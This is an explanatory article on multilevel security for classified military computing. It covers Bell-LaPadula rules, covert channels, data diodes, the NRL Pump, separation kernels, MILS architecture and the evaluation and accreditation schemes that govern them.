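# Separation Kernels and Cross-Domain Guards in Classified and High-Assurance Military Systems

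## Classification levels and the problem of joining them

Separation kernels and cross-domain guards are tools for handling secrets at different classification levels on computers. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated compartments (partitions) and allows only listed flows of information between them. A guard stands between two networks, inspects each item crossing between them, and passes, changes or blocks it by rule. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need these tools because they must keep secrets from people without permission to see them, yet must often get part of the same information to those same people within hours. Much of the field's underlying research began in the United States around 1970 with military money, and most of the vocabulary still comes from there.

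### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) described four sensitivity levels in the American system: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, ranked by the harm an enemy could do with the information. A person receives a clearance up to one of these levels after an investigation, which is more thorough for higher levels. Even a cleared person may read a document only if its holder judges that they have a need to know, meaning a specific reason in their job. For certain subjects, such as nuclear weapons, the government formalizes this requirement by creating a compartment, and a reader must be admitted separately to every compartment marked on the document. Some documents carry a further caveat such as "originator controlled", which means that the originator must approve any wider distribution.

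Because of compartments, some classifications cannot be ranked against each other. A full classification is a pair, a sensitivity level and a set of compartments, and the pair (a, c) ranks at or above (b, d) only if a ≥ b and c contains every compartment in d. Secret with the nuclear compartment therefore ranks above plain Secret, but neither above nor below plain Top Secret. A document that combines material from the last two must be classified Top Secret with the nuclear compartment, so fewer people can read it. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, which usually means one such classification.

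This works tolerably for paper documents. A document is either in a safe or in the hands of someone with a clearance, and the tools used to write it do not copy it elsewhere. Computers are harder to secure because people rarely write the programs they run. Landwehr gives the example of a program that displays documents on a screen and also makes a copy for its author. A program like this, which appears useful but leaks information, is called a Trojan horse, and much of the theory in this field is about making Trojan horses harmless.

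One response is to give each domain its own machines. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, in *vCDS*, call this a "swivel-chair setup", in which an analyst turns from one network's workstation to the next. Suppose she has one workstation on a Top Secret network and one on a Secret network, and a spy reports that the enemy will attack at dawn (the spy example is from Karger (2005), *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*). The defenders need the warning, but they hold Secret clearances and must not learn who the spy is. The analyst has to remove every hint of the source, make sure that nobody alters the text between her check and its release, and put it on the Secret network before dawn.

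The analyst can read a one-line warning on one screen and type it on the other, but she has to copy a map with forty overlays to a disc. She then has to be sure that everything on the disc is safe to release, including any data the mapping software stores in the file but does not display. Karger assumes that the analyst can easily tell what is safe, but admits in a footnote that sanitizing a report is often "very tricky".

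### The Bell-LaPadula rules

With a single computer that held both levels, she would not need the disc. The US Air Force paid for research on such machines in the early 1970s, and D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation produced the model that became the field's starting point. They published the first version in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They added the second of the two rules below slightly later, once they began to distinguish reading from writing.

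In the model, a subject is a running program acting for a user, and an object is a file or other container. Every object has a classification, and every subject has a current level, which cannot exceed its user's clearance.

- No reading up: a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at or above the object's.
- No writing down: a subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at or above the subject's.

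The technical literature calls the second rule the star-property. A subject that both reads and writes an object must be at exactly that object's level.

The first rule carries over from the handling of paper documents. The need for the second can be seen in ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system without it that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s and installed at several places in the Pentagon. ADEPT-50 checked every read, and it gave each new file the highest level of anything that the user's job had read so far, but it did not stop a job from writing to an older file at a lower level. As Landwehr points out, a Trojan horse could copy classified text into an existing unclassified file, where its author could collect it. Under Bell-LaPadula, the operating system refuses this write because the Trojan horse runs at the level of the user's session, say Top Secret, and the old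 file is unclassified. The rule is attractive because it gives this protection without anyone having to examine the program.

On this machine, the analyst opens the spy's report at Top Secret, deletes the references to the source, and tries to save the one remaining line in a Secret file. The operating system refuses that write too. Its decision depends only on the two labels, not on the text, so it cannot distinguish a warning to the defenders from the theft of the whole report. Landwehr judged that the model's main problems lie in what it disallows, since it blocks many operations that are in fact secure.

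The write rule restrains programs but does very little to restrain people. A user with a Top Secret clearance can open a session at Secret and type the warning from memory, and a traitor could do the same with the whole report. Tom Van Vleck wrote in a 1990 note on Multicians, a site about the Multics time-sharing system, that a spy can always memorize a secret and that the write rule is meant to protect honest users from Trojan horses. The swivel chair works for the same reason, since the analyst carries the information down a level by remembering it.

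The rule against writing down also restricts ordinary networking. When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver returns acknowledgements, and if the receiver is at the higher level, every acknowledgement is a write down. Karger concludes that network connections are generally useful only between machines at exactly the same level, unless the link is truly one-way.

A working system needs exceptions to the rule that information may not flow to a lower classification level. Downgrading lowers the classification of information, either because it was originally classified too high or because its sensitive parts have since been removed. McLean (1987) observed that a model that never let the level of an object in use change would be too restrictive. Bell and LaPadula's own answer was the trusted subject, a program that may move information against the general policy because someone has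 judged that it will not abuse the privilege. Guards need this privilege, and so do printer queues, which must delete lower-level files after printing them. As Landwehr noted, the model offers little guidance on which programs should have the privilege. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) based his case for the separation kernel on that gap.

Checking the program's code is not enough, because judging the content can also be hard. Landwehr gives the example of a picture of the Statue of Liberty with the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified alone, but together they might be Top Secret, so a program that inspected items one at a time would pass both.

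### Covert channels

Both rules govern reading and writing, but a program can also signal to another through its effect on the machine they share. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, used the term covert channel for a path that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the system load. The official American definition, which Gligor (1993) quotes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, is wider and covers any channel through which a program can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

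A Trojan horse in a Top Secret program can send data to a Secret program through the timing of a processor they share. Mantel and Sudbrock (2007) describe a scheme of this kind. Suppose the programs take turns of up to 10 milliseconds. The sender gives up its turn at once to send a 0 and uses the whole turn to send a 1. The receiver always uses its full turn and reads the clock at the start of each one. A gap of about 10 milliseconds since its last turn began means 0, and a gap of about 20 means 1. If 0s and 1s are equally common, a bit takes 15 milliseconds on average, so the sender can transmit about 67 bits a second and leak a 256-bit encryption key in under four seconds. Neither program opens a file it should not or makes a write that the operating system could refuse.

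Timing channels can also work on real machines, which are noisier than this. Van Vleck recalls telling a colleague in about 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later his friend Bob Mullen showed him two programs running on a Multics machine at MIT under average load. Whatever a person typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. The sending program signalled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public file, and the receiving program timed its own reads of those pages to find out which were already in memory.

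Noise does not close such a channel, because suitable coding can still get the message through, as Lampson had already argued. Closing it reduces performance. To stop signalling through the processor, for example, the operating system would have to reserve time for the higher levels and leave the processor idle whenever they had no work. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting its rate instead, which would reduce performance less.

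### System-high operation

Most organisations have avoided these difficulties with a cruder arrangement called system-high operation, in which everybody on a network is cleared for the most sensitive data on it. A Trojan horse inside the network therefore has no uncleared user there to leak to. Karger wrote in 2005 that most classified systems in the US Department of Defense ran this way. One was the SIPR network, which carried information marked from Unclassified up to Secret and required every user to have at least a Secret clearance. One exception was the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon, which ran a Multics system that processed Top Secret information and admitted some users with only Secret clearances.

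System-high operation relieves the operating system of much of the work of keeping levels apart and moves that work to the edge of the network. If nothing inside the network reliably separates unclassified files from secret ones, every outgoing file must be treated as Secret until someone establishes otherwise. People on the higher network also want the lower network's data, and without a connection they keep second copies and carry updates across by hand, which Karger considered the biggest problem with the arrangement. Inside the network, users cleared for everything do not necessarily need to know everything, and Landwehr had warned that without strict controls a user could secretly browse every file up to their clearance.

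### Evaluation, approval and accreditation

Three official acts stand between a security product and its use on secret data, and people outside the field often run them together.

Evaluation means examining a product against stated requirements, regardless of who may later buy it. In the United States, the requirements came from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, better known as the *Orange Book*. It graded systems in four divisions, from D up to A, which contained classes such as B2 and B3. Covert channel analysis was required only from B2 up.

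Approving a class of uses means deciding what sort of job a product with a given evaluation result may do. Karger reports that in the United States, a rating of B1 or below was once typical for system-high operation, B2 for a system on which some users lacked clearance for the most highly classified data, and B3 or above for full multilevel use. An office of the National Security Agency now sets the requirements for devices that connect security domains.

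Accreditation, now usually called authorization, applies to one installed system. The *Orange Book* glossary defines it as the official authorization to process sensitive information in the system's operational environment. It covers physical, personnel and procedural controls as well as hardware and software, and an official accepts the risk of running that system in a particular building with particular users. The *aqua book*, the National Computer Security Center's guide to security modelling, describes the normal order as evaluation of the commercial product followed by accreditation for a particular environment.

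IBM's PR/SM, which divides a mainframe into partitions, shows why the difference matters. Its evaluation certificate covers a configuration in which the partitions share essentially nothing. Karger notes that a customer who switches on the limited sharing the product also offers is no longer running an evaluated configuration. The certificate is still valid for the product but doesn't cover that installation, and only the accrediting official can decide whether to accept it.

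The Common Criteria, an international scheme that later replaced the *Orange Book*, separates what a product must do from how rigorously it is examined. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, rates the rigour of the examination from 1 to 7, with formal specification and proof at the top. Karger roughly matches B1 and below to EAL4 and below, B2 to EAL5, and B3 and above to EAL6 and above, and reserves "high assurance" for EAL6 and 7. A high EAL can still be of little use to a buyer whose security needs exceed the requirements the product was evaluated against. Daughety and colleagues, who wanted proofs instead, cite the complaint that evaluators test the paperwork and not the product.

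### Four positions

Practitioners and researchers have proposed four main ways out of the analyst's difficulty.

- Keep separate machines and networks for each security domain, and where data must move, use a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry it in one direction only.
- Put the domains on one computer and rely on a separation kernel small enough for people to check it thoroughly, or even to prove it correct.
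- Keep the networks apart but join them through guards that a national authority has approved and a responsible official has accredited for the site.
- Reduce the number of boundaries, attach labels to the data itself, and decide access for each person and item.

Supporters of the first two approaches disagree about whether anyone can show that software separation holds on real hardware, including against timing channels. The case for guards, and for paying for any strict boundary, depends on whether secrets escape through the connection between networks or are carried out on disc by cleared people. Advocates of fewer boundaries suspect that existing ones survive because of the accreditation process rather than on their merits, since an official takes a personal risk by removing a boundary but not by keeping it.

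## The case for separate machines and one-way links

A covert channel runs through something that two programs share, and ruling it out requires understanding the software that manages the shared resource and the hardware beneath it. Two computers on unconnected networks share no such resource, so it matters much less how well their operating systems keep security levels apart. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, describes isolation as one of the military's preferred methods, but far from ideal because most applications need some exchange of information.

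A data diode lets data pass between two networks in only one direction, and it has no part that could carry a signal back. Even an attacker who controlled every computer on both networks could not send a message through it the wrong way, so keeping secrets in does not depend on the software on either side. A firewall can also block return traffic, but only while its code and settings are correct, and an attacker or a careless administrator can change both.

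### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic network port has a light source for sending and a detector for receiving, with one fibre for each. A data diode uses a single fibre, with a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a simple version made with a light-emitting diode and a photodetector. Its inventor, Curt Nilsen, wanted people on classified systems to have unclassified data from arms control monitoring. Stevens, in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, found both the hardware and the software for such a link "quite simple" to construct.

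The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a Dutch commercial product, is an aluminium box with a port for each network. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023), the document that sets out what its evaluators had to check, describes how it works. Light from the sending network enters through a fibre, and a photocell turns it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box to a light source, which turns it back into light on a single fibre leading to the receiving network. The port at that end cannot convert light into a signal, so light shone back into it has no effect. The box has no software, firmware, programmable logic, memory or settings, so even its owner cannot reconfigure it.

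The sending side has a second fibre because the sending computer's equipment needs an answering light to establish a link. The box produces that light, which normally carries nothing from the receiving network. But if someone on that network could switch the box's power off and on, the light would go off and on too, and a Trojan horse could use it to signal slowly to the sending network. Fox therefore requires a power supply that the receiving network cannot control. The buyer must also protect the box as strictly as the more sensitive of the two networks, and ensure that any other links between them are diodes pointing the same way.

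### Sending without acknowledgements

Most network software cannot use a one-way link directly. TCP, the protocol beneath most file transfers, opens each connection with an exchange of messages and then resends anything the receiver does not acknowledge. The usual solution is to put a proxy computer at each end of the link to handle two-way communication with the network on its side. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists this protocol termination among the functions of a diode.

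1. The user's program sends the file to a proxy on the Secret network, which acknowledges it in the normal way.
2. The proxy cuts the file into numbered blocks, adds some redundancy, and sends the blocks through the diode with a protocol that expects no reply, such as UDP. It must not send faster than the far side can receive.
3. A second proxy, on the Top Secret network, puts the blocks in order, uses the numbers to find any gaps, and repairs what it can.
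4. The second proxy opens its own ordinary connection to the destination and delivers the file.

Ogurtsov and colleagues wrote similar software. They had no one-way fibre, so they simulated one and got about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly the same speed as with their two-way protocols.

The weakness of a one-way link is that the sending proxy gets no notice when a block is lost. Suppose a file takes 10,000 blocks, and each block sent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost. The chance that they all arrive is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. If the proxy sends every block twice, a block is missing only when both copies are lost, which happens once in 100 million. The whole file then arrives 99.99% of the time.

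Sending everything twice halves the capacity of the link, and error-correcting codes protect against lost blocks with less extra traffic. The simplest code follows every 100 blocks with one extra block that combines them bit by bit, so the receiver can rebuild any single missing block from the others. A transfer then fails only if some group loses two or more blocks. On the same assumptions, the file arrives complete about 99.5% of the time for 1% more traffic, and codes with more repair blocks are more reliable still.

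It is doubtful that the two copies would be lost independently. A full buffer or a crashed receiver loses thousands of blocks, so two copies sent back to back would both be lost. The proxy can send the second copy some minutes later, which helps with short failures. For long ones, an operator on the receiving side can read the missing block numbers off the screen and telephone for another copy, although that call also sends information from the high side to the low side.

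### What a diode protects, and what it lets through

Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh describe two ways to install the same one-way device. In the first, the sensitive network is on the receiving side. Mail, web material, intercepted telephone traffic and software updates come in, and nothing goes out, which protects the network's secrets. In the second, the sensitive network is on the sending side. A factory or power plant sends live readings to an office network for monitoring, and nobody on the office network can send anything back to tamper with the machinery. This arrangement does not protect secrecy, since whatever the plant's computers send will arrive.

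In both cases the box passes on whatever it receives without interpreting it, so inspecting content requires a guard. A diode pointing into a Top Secret network will carry an infected software update as readily as a clean one. The malware can then delete or corrupt files, although its author cannot steer it or receive anything from it through the diode. It may still get out another way, such as on a disc that somebody carries across, as in the known breaches of air-gapped networks.

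A diode also does not solve the problem of the analyst with the spy's report, who needs to send a one-line warning down to the defenders. She cannot send it through a diode that only carries data up to her Top Secret network, and a diode that carries data down would let the whole report through as easily as the warning.

### Why diodes get the highest ratings

Fox's diode is certified under Common Criteria at EAL7+, which means EAL7, the highest level, plus two extra requirements. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010) claimed that level for an earlier version. Arbit, a Danish manufacturer, announced an EAL7+ certificate for its own diode and said the diode was one of only two products in the world listed at that level. Corsec's *Everfox Data Guard Now Common Criteria Evaluated* reports a lower level, EAL4+, for a guard.

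The Fox device can achieve EAL7 because evaluators have so little to examine. EAL7 requires a formal model of the security policy, a design presented partly in formal notation, a complete mapping from design to implementation, and complete independent testing. Meeting these requirements can take years for an operating system. The Fox policy has only two rules, which allow information to flow from the sending side to the receiving side and forbid the reverse. The box has no memory, so evaluators do not have to consider its possible states, and a single component enforces both rules on every flow.

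Diodes do not automatically get a high rating, and Owl Computing, an American maker, had one evaluated only to EAL2. Even the EAL7+ certificate that TÜV Rheinland Nederland issued for the Fox diode is recognized internationally only for components up to EAL2, or EAL4 under a separate European agreement. Officials in other countries have no duty to accept the rest, which makes the certificate less useful to foreign buyers than its rating suggests. According to CCEVS's *Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device*, the US National Security Agency added its own analysis to the evaluation of an Australian-developed diode in 2005.

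The EAL7+ certificate covers the diode itself but not the proxies, which contain nearly all the code in a working installation. This hardly matters for secrecy, because an attacker who takes over the receiving proxy can lose or alter files but still cannot send any back through the diode. That protection is the best part of the case for diodes. Buyers who care about whether the right data arrives have to examine the proxies separately.

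### The Naval Research Laboratory Pump

An occasional lost block is tolerable in a news feed, but less so in a database whose copy must match the original. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a device for such cases. The Pump returns acknowledgements to the low network but randomizes their timing.

The need for this is clearest with a plain buffered gateway. While the buffer has room, the gateway stores and acknowledges each message at once, so the sender learns nothing about the high network. When the buffer is full, the gateway must wait for the high network to accept a message, so the sender can measure the high network's response time. A Trojan horse on the high side can therefore fill the buffer by accepting nothing for a while, then signal by accepting messages quickly or slowly.

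Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, calculated how much this could leak if the Trojan horse can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. The number of sequences of acknowledgement times that add up to *k* milliseconds follows the Fibonacci rule, N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2), so it grows by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, 0.69 bits per millisecond, or nearly 700 bits a second.

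Real networks are noisier. When Ogurtsov and colleagues tried a plain gateway on 66 MHz computers, a deliberate delay was recognizable in only about one acknowledgement in four. They estimated the channel's capacity at 33 bits a second. That is probably too high, because it assumes the average of 3 milliseconds per acknowledgement that they measured while nobody was signalling.

The Pump also stores each message and acknowledges it itself, but only after a random delay. It bases the average delay on how long the high network took to accept the last *m* messages. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver does, which tends to keep the buffer from filling, but it can't easily detect the timing of any single response by the high network. Kang and Moskowitz drew the delays from an exponential distribution because it has no upper limit. If the random delays never exceeded 10 milliseconds,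 an extra wait of 12 would be an unmistakable signal.

To fill the buffer, a Trojan horse must accept messages slowly, but this raises the moving average and makes every later acknowledgement slower and noisier. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1/(nO) bits per unit of time, compared with 1/O for the plain gateway, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds and *O* is the fixed time an acknowledgement takes. If *O* is 1 millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10. A 256-bit key would then take 26 seconds to leak instead of a quarter of a second, which is still fast enough to be a concern.

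The bound is also less certain than it appears. Kang and Moskowitz derived it by considering three strategies for the Trojan horse, but for the one that makes small changes to the moving average, they offered a judgement instead of a full analysis. Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that other strategies might do better. They also pointed out that the moving average is itself a many-bit number that passes from the high half of the device to the low half with every message.

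Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, lets exactly one bit pass between the halves every *T* seconds. The bit tells the low half to raise or lower the rate of acknowledgements by a fixed step. The channel therefore cannot exceed 1/T bits a second, whatever the Trojan horse does, provided that the two halves do not affect each other in some other way, such as by sharing a processor. With *T* at 10 seconds, a sender that can reach 100 kilobytes a second and steps of 10 kilobytes a second, the buffer never needs more than 5.5 megabytes. The 256-bit key would take about 43 minutes. Ogurtsov and colleagues compared the methods like this, with throughput as a fraction of the plain gateway's:

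| Method | Covert channel | Exact limit on the channel | Reliable delivery | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Pump | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Quantized Pump, basic version | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| One-way link with a buffer | None | Not needed | No | Not compared |

Kang and Moskowitz measured a performance loss of about a tenth in the Pump while a Trojan horse was signalling. Their claim that the Pump loses almost no performance applies only when there is no Trojan horse.

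Any of these devices that returns information to the sender still has some leakage. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) notes that the Pump must tell the low network when a connection fails, so a Trojan horse can signal by breaking connections. The Pump enforces a minimum time between reconnections and logs any connection that fails often. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) had already argued that capacity is not a sufficient measure of the danger, since a single bit is enough to tell an enemy whether an attack is coming. The laboratory's *History and Heritage* page now describes the Pump as working "without leakage of information" from high to low, which is more than its designers claimed.

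The Pump also lacks the advantage that makes diodes attractive, because its hardware version has two microprocessors running code that somebody has to trust. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck's *The Pump* reports that the laboratory finished this version in January 2004, that the Navy accredited it as a type, and that about 60 were in use, at $3,000 each for defence customers. The lessons it lists include the need for "patient and flexible customers" and for funding to carry a research device through to a certified product. According to Australia's DST Group, more than 4,500 devices from its Starlight programme of one-way links were in daily use around the world by October 2002. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most buyers could do without acknowledgements.

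### Work that needs replies

The usual objection to separate machines and one-way links is that people rarely work in one direction. They search, ask follow-up questions and edit documents together. Supporters of strict separation reply that much military traffic is already one-way. Bulk sensor data, outside mail, software updates and audit logs can all flow up to a more sensitive network without anything coming back.

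Many tasks that look two-way can also be split into a one-way transfer and work done on the high network. Kang and colleagues planned to use the Pump to copy a low database continuously into a high one. An analyst on the high network can query the copy as often as she likes, and her queries and the answers stay on that network. This removes the need for the hand-carried updates that Karger complained about. It works for a database chosen in advance, but much less well for the open internet.

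Where the sender only needs to know that a message arrived, the reply can be very small. Ogurtsov and colleagues describe David Goldschlag's proposal for a separate device beside the one-way link. If the high side acknowledges the message within a fixed period, the device signals the low side at the end of that period, so the signal's timing carries no information. If no acknowledgement comes, the device shuts the link down until somebody resets it by hand, so a Trojan horse can use the silence as a signal only once per reset.

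The remaining replies carry real content downwards, and supporters of separation think sending them should be awkward. Even a search sent from a Top Secret machine to the internet reveals the analyst's interests to whoever runs the search engine. Supporters would rather have a person or a guard check a few short messages before they cross than keep a session open between the levels.

An organisation can send such messages through a second diode that points down, and American rules for guards now call for one-way hardware where a link touches a less trusted network. But two diodes pointing in opposite directions violate Fox's condition that all units point the same way. The secrecy of the high network then depends on whatever checks the downward traffic, which the EAL7+ certificates do not cover. Under strict separation, an analyst who needs a live conversation across the boundary can only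 use the second workstation they already have.

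## The case for one machine divided by a separation kernel

Two workstations keep two classification levels apart, but each further domain needs another computer, and a fighter aircraft or portable radio has little room for one. Supporters of separation kernels want one computer to do the work of several while keeping the protection of separate machines. They still start from Rushby's 1981 paper, which began by criticizing the security kernels of the time. A security kernel is the core of an operating system that enforces a policy such as Bell-LaPadula on every other program.

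### Programs that must break the rules

A printer spooler, the program that queues files for a shared printer, shows the problem. If the spooler and its queued files are all at the highest level, a user with a lower clearance cannot check whether a job has printed. Designers therefore gave each queued file its owner's level and ran the spooler at the highest level so it could read them all. Deleting a lower-level file after printing then counted as writing to a lower level, which the security policy forbade, so the spooler needed an exemption.

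KSOS, an American security kernel from the late 1970s, needed exemptions of this kind for spoolers, backup programs and parts of its network software. The system's security then depended on those programs as well as the kernel. Rushby objected that nobody had worked out what to prove about a kernel together with its exempt programs.

The ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, was a worse fit. Messages went up freely, but a Security Watch Officer had to approve each one going down. The guard ran on KSOS, whose kernel let information flow only upwards, so the guard needed trusted programs to bypass that rule for downward messages. Landwehr reported that verifying those programs took far more resources than planned. Rushby could not see what the kernel contributed to the guard's security.

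He blamed the idea that one central mechanism should impose one policy on everything. A printing service has to put the right classification on each header page and keep two users' jobs from mixing, and neither requirement follows from a general rule against reading up and writing down.

### Separate boxes on one processor

Rushby's remedy was to design the system as if every component had its own computer. Each user gets a private machine connected only to a shared file server. The file server runs a single program, so it needs no operating system, and it is the only component that has to enforce the security levels. The rest of the security comes from the lack of connections between users' machines.

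Printing requires one more component, a printer server with its own communication lines. The printer server must be able to ask the file server to delete queued files at any level, which is an unusual service. In this design, that is a specific request between two components, so the designer can work out its consequences. A conventional kernel would instead give the spooler general permission to write down to lower levels.

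Rushby expected sceptics to object that the components still depend on each other, and that both servers also depend on whatever checks users' identities. He answered that a conventional system has the same dependencies, but they are harder to see. That seems right, though separation makes the dependencies easier to examine without reducing their number.

He brought a kernel back only at this point. Buying a computer for every component is often too expensive, so a separation kernel makes one processor behave like separate computers connected by wires. The test is whether the shared machine is indistinguishable, to each component, from a machine of its own. If a kernel passes, the shared system should keep all the security of the separate computers.

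Such a kernel contains no classification levels, and the trusted components need no special privileges from it. A downgrader is a partition with one line coming in and another going out. Evaluators can therefore check the kernel and the downgrader separately, which was Rushby's main aim. He also sketched a method of proving that a kernel passes the test. Specialists still dispute how far such proofs hold on real hardware.

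A separation kernel resembles a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several operating systems share one computer. Unlike a virtual machine monitor, it need not copy the underlying hardware exactly, but it must supply the communication lines.

### How the kernel keeps partitions apart

Rushby's example was the Secure User Environment, or SUE, which ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England. It used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Later kernels do the same basic jobs more flexibly.

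Each partition gets its own region of memory. The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode and controls the memory management unit, the hardware that checks every address a program uses. The Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), the standard American requirements for such kernels, includes an example of a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. The kernel has the first half gigabyte, one partition has the range from 1.5 to 3 gigabytes, and another has the range from 3 to 4.

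The same hardware can protect devices, because on many machines a device's controls appear as memory addresses. The kernel can place a network card's controls inside one partition's region, where no other partition can reach them. When the card interrupts the processor, the kernel only passes the interrupt on to that partition. Some devices can copy data straight into memory without going through the memory management unit. The SUE banned such transfers. Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues (2008), in *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing*, still called these devices problematic, but expected forthcoming processors to solve the problem.

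Processor time is harder to divide safely than memory. The SUE had no time slots, so each partition ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. Rushby regarded a partition that never did so as a reliability problem, not a security problem, because all the partitions served a single application. But a partition that controls when it gives up the processor can use that timing to send signals, as in the scheme of 10-millisecond turns that Mantel and Sudbrock described.

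Fixed time slots stop that signal. Suppose two partitions each get 10 milliseconds in every 20. If the sender stops after 1 millisecond, the kernel leaves the processor idle for the other 9, and the receiver starts at its usual time. Boettcher and colleagues mention a compromise that wastes less time, in which the kernel gives each group of partitions with similar security attributes a fixed slot and shares it among the group's members as they need it.

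The kernel must also clear away anything one partition leaves behind that the next could read. At each switch it saves the processor's registers in an area belonging to the outgoing partition and loads the incoming partition's values. It must wipe memory before reassigning it to another partition. The cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, is harder to deal with because a high partition can empty it to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0, and the next partition can tell which by timing its own reads.

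Clearing the cache at every switch removes that signal, but it makes each partition start slowly. It does not help when two processor cores share a cache and run different partitions simultaneously, because there is no switch between them. Boettcher and colleagues add that a program can signal by computing intensively to raise the processor's temperature.

An administrator writes a configuration file that lists which programs and memory belong to each partition, how much processor time each one gets, and which flows the kernel should permit. A tool translates the file into binary, and before loading it, the start-up software checks that nobody has altered it. The kernel refuses any flow that the file does not permit. If an operation would cause several flows, the kernel must refuse the whole operation unless the file permits every one of them. A permitted flow may work through a simple mailbox,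 or the kernel may move a block of memory from the sender's region to the receiver's.

In the simplest kernels, the settings in the configuration file cannot change until the next restart. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine explain in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that a kernel may need to change them sooner, for example if a device fails during a mission. The profile therefore lets a kernel switch to another layout that an administrator prepared in advance. Arbitrary changes while the system runs are much harder to justify, because each one creates a new policy that somebody has to check.

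### MILS: kernel, middleware and applications

By the late 1990s, kernels could switch partitions tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. Designers could then move file storage and message routing out of the operating system and into separate partitions without losing too much speed. Boettcher and colleagues also describe a change in users' needs. Many applications had to process several classification levels at once but passed very little between them. This requirement was called Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS), and the architecture that met it took the same name.

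A MILS system has three layers. The hardware and the separation kernel are at the bottom. Middleware is above them and manages resources that several partitions share, such as the disk, screen and network. Applications are at the top, and most of them do not need to be trusted.

On a MILS workstation, the analyst with the spy's report would have one partition running Windows or Linux at Top Secret and another at Secret. A small trusted program would manage the keyboard, mouse and screen they share. She would no longer have to turn her chair, although she would still need some approved way to move the warning from one partition to the other.

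Middleware usually needs trust, even when its job seems harmless. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained why by comparing a computer to an office of untrusted clerks. The clerks work in separate rooms according to their levels and fetch folders from vaults, and a guard in the hallway decides which vaults each clerk may enter. In one Unclassified vault, a filing clerk keeps 26 folders sorted by size. A Secret clerk visits six times and asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest. Every request is legal, but as positions in the alphabet the numbers spell ENIGMA, which the filing clerk can write in an Unclassified folder. A file system that serves several levels and remembers requests can leak in the same way.

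MILS designers usually ask four things of every component that enforces part of the policy, and shorten them to NEAT:

- Non-bypassable: there is no other path by which information can avoid the component's check.
- Evaluatable: the component is small and simple enough for people to examine thoroughly.
- Always invoked: the check runs on every access or message, and not only when a connection opens.
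- Tamperproof: no unauthorised program can change the component's code, settings or data.

Most of this list goes back to the Anderson Panel, whose 1972 report required the mechanism that checks accesses to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse. Rushby pointed out that only smallness concerns the mechanism itself, while the other two requirements depend on its surroundings. Even a perfect guard in the hallway would achieve nothing if the clerks' rooms had connecting doors. In a MILS system the separation kernel provides the isolation, so a guard or a file system running above it does not have to defend its own memory or watch for data bypassing it.

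The commercial hope was that different firms would sell kernels and middleware, each already evaluated, and that a systems integrator would combine them. Boettcher and colleagues wrote that the integrator would still have to show that the trusted components' individual policies add up to the policy of the whole system, and that the kernel and the other sharing components, as configured, provide exactly the intended lines of communication. They called this reuse of earlier evaluations "a bold idea" and noted that safety authorities did not certify partitioned avionics that way.

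The kernel's small size can also understate how much code must be correct. Boettcher and colleagues estimate that the kernel has a few thousand lines of code, compared with ten thousand or more for a typical avionics kernel. But they concede that other sharing components may be larger than the kernel, and that trusted partitions need a library of basic functions that must be correct.

### What the 2007 profile required

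The National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate wrote its profile for what American defence policy calls high robustness, a rating that combines the strength of a product's protections with confidence that they work. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* that even a product at EAL7 would fall short of high robustness if the evaluation left out the hardware. The agency has since withdrawn the profile, but its rules still usefully describe what a separation kernel should do.

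A conforming product had to isolate its partitions, control every flow between them, protect processor time, memory and devices, and keep the kernel's own data separate from anything programs could reach. It also had to record security events, start up in a secure state and recover after failures. Customers had to have a cryptographic way to check that their copy was the one the developer had sent. The developer had to keep the design small and analyse it for covert channels. The profile did not require logins, user interfaces or encryption of users' data, which were left to software in the partitions. It mixed requirements from EAL6 and EAL7 with its own, so it claimed no EAL.

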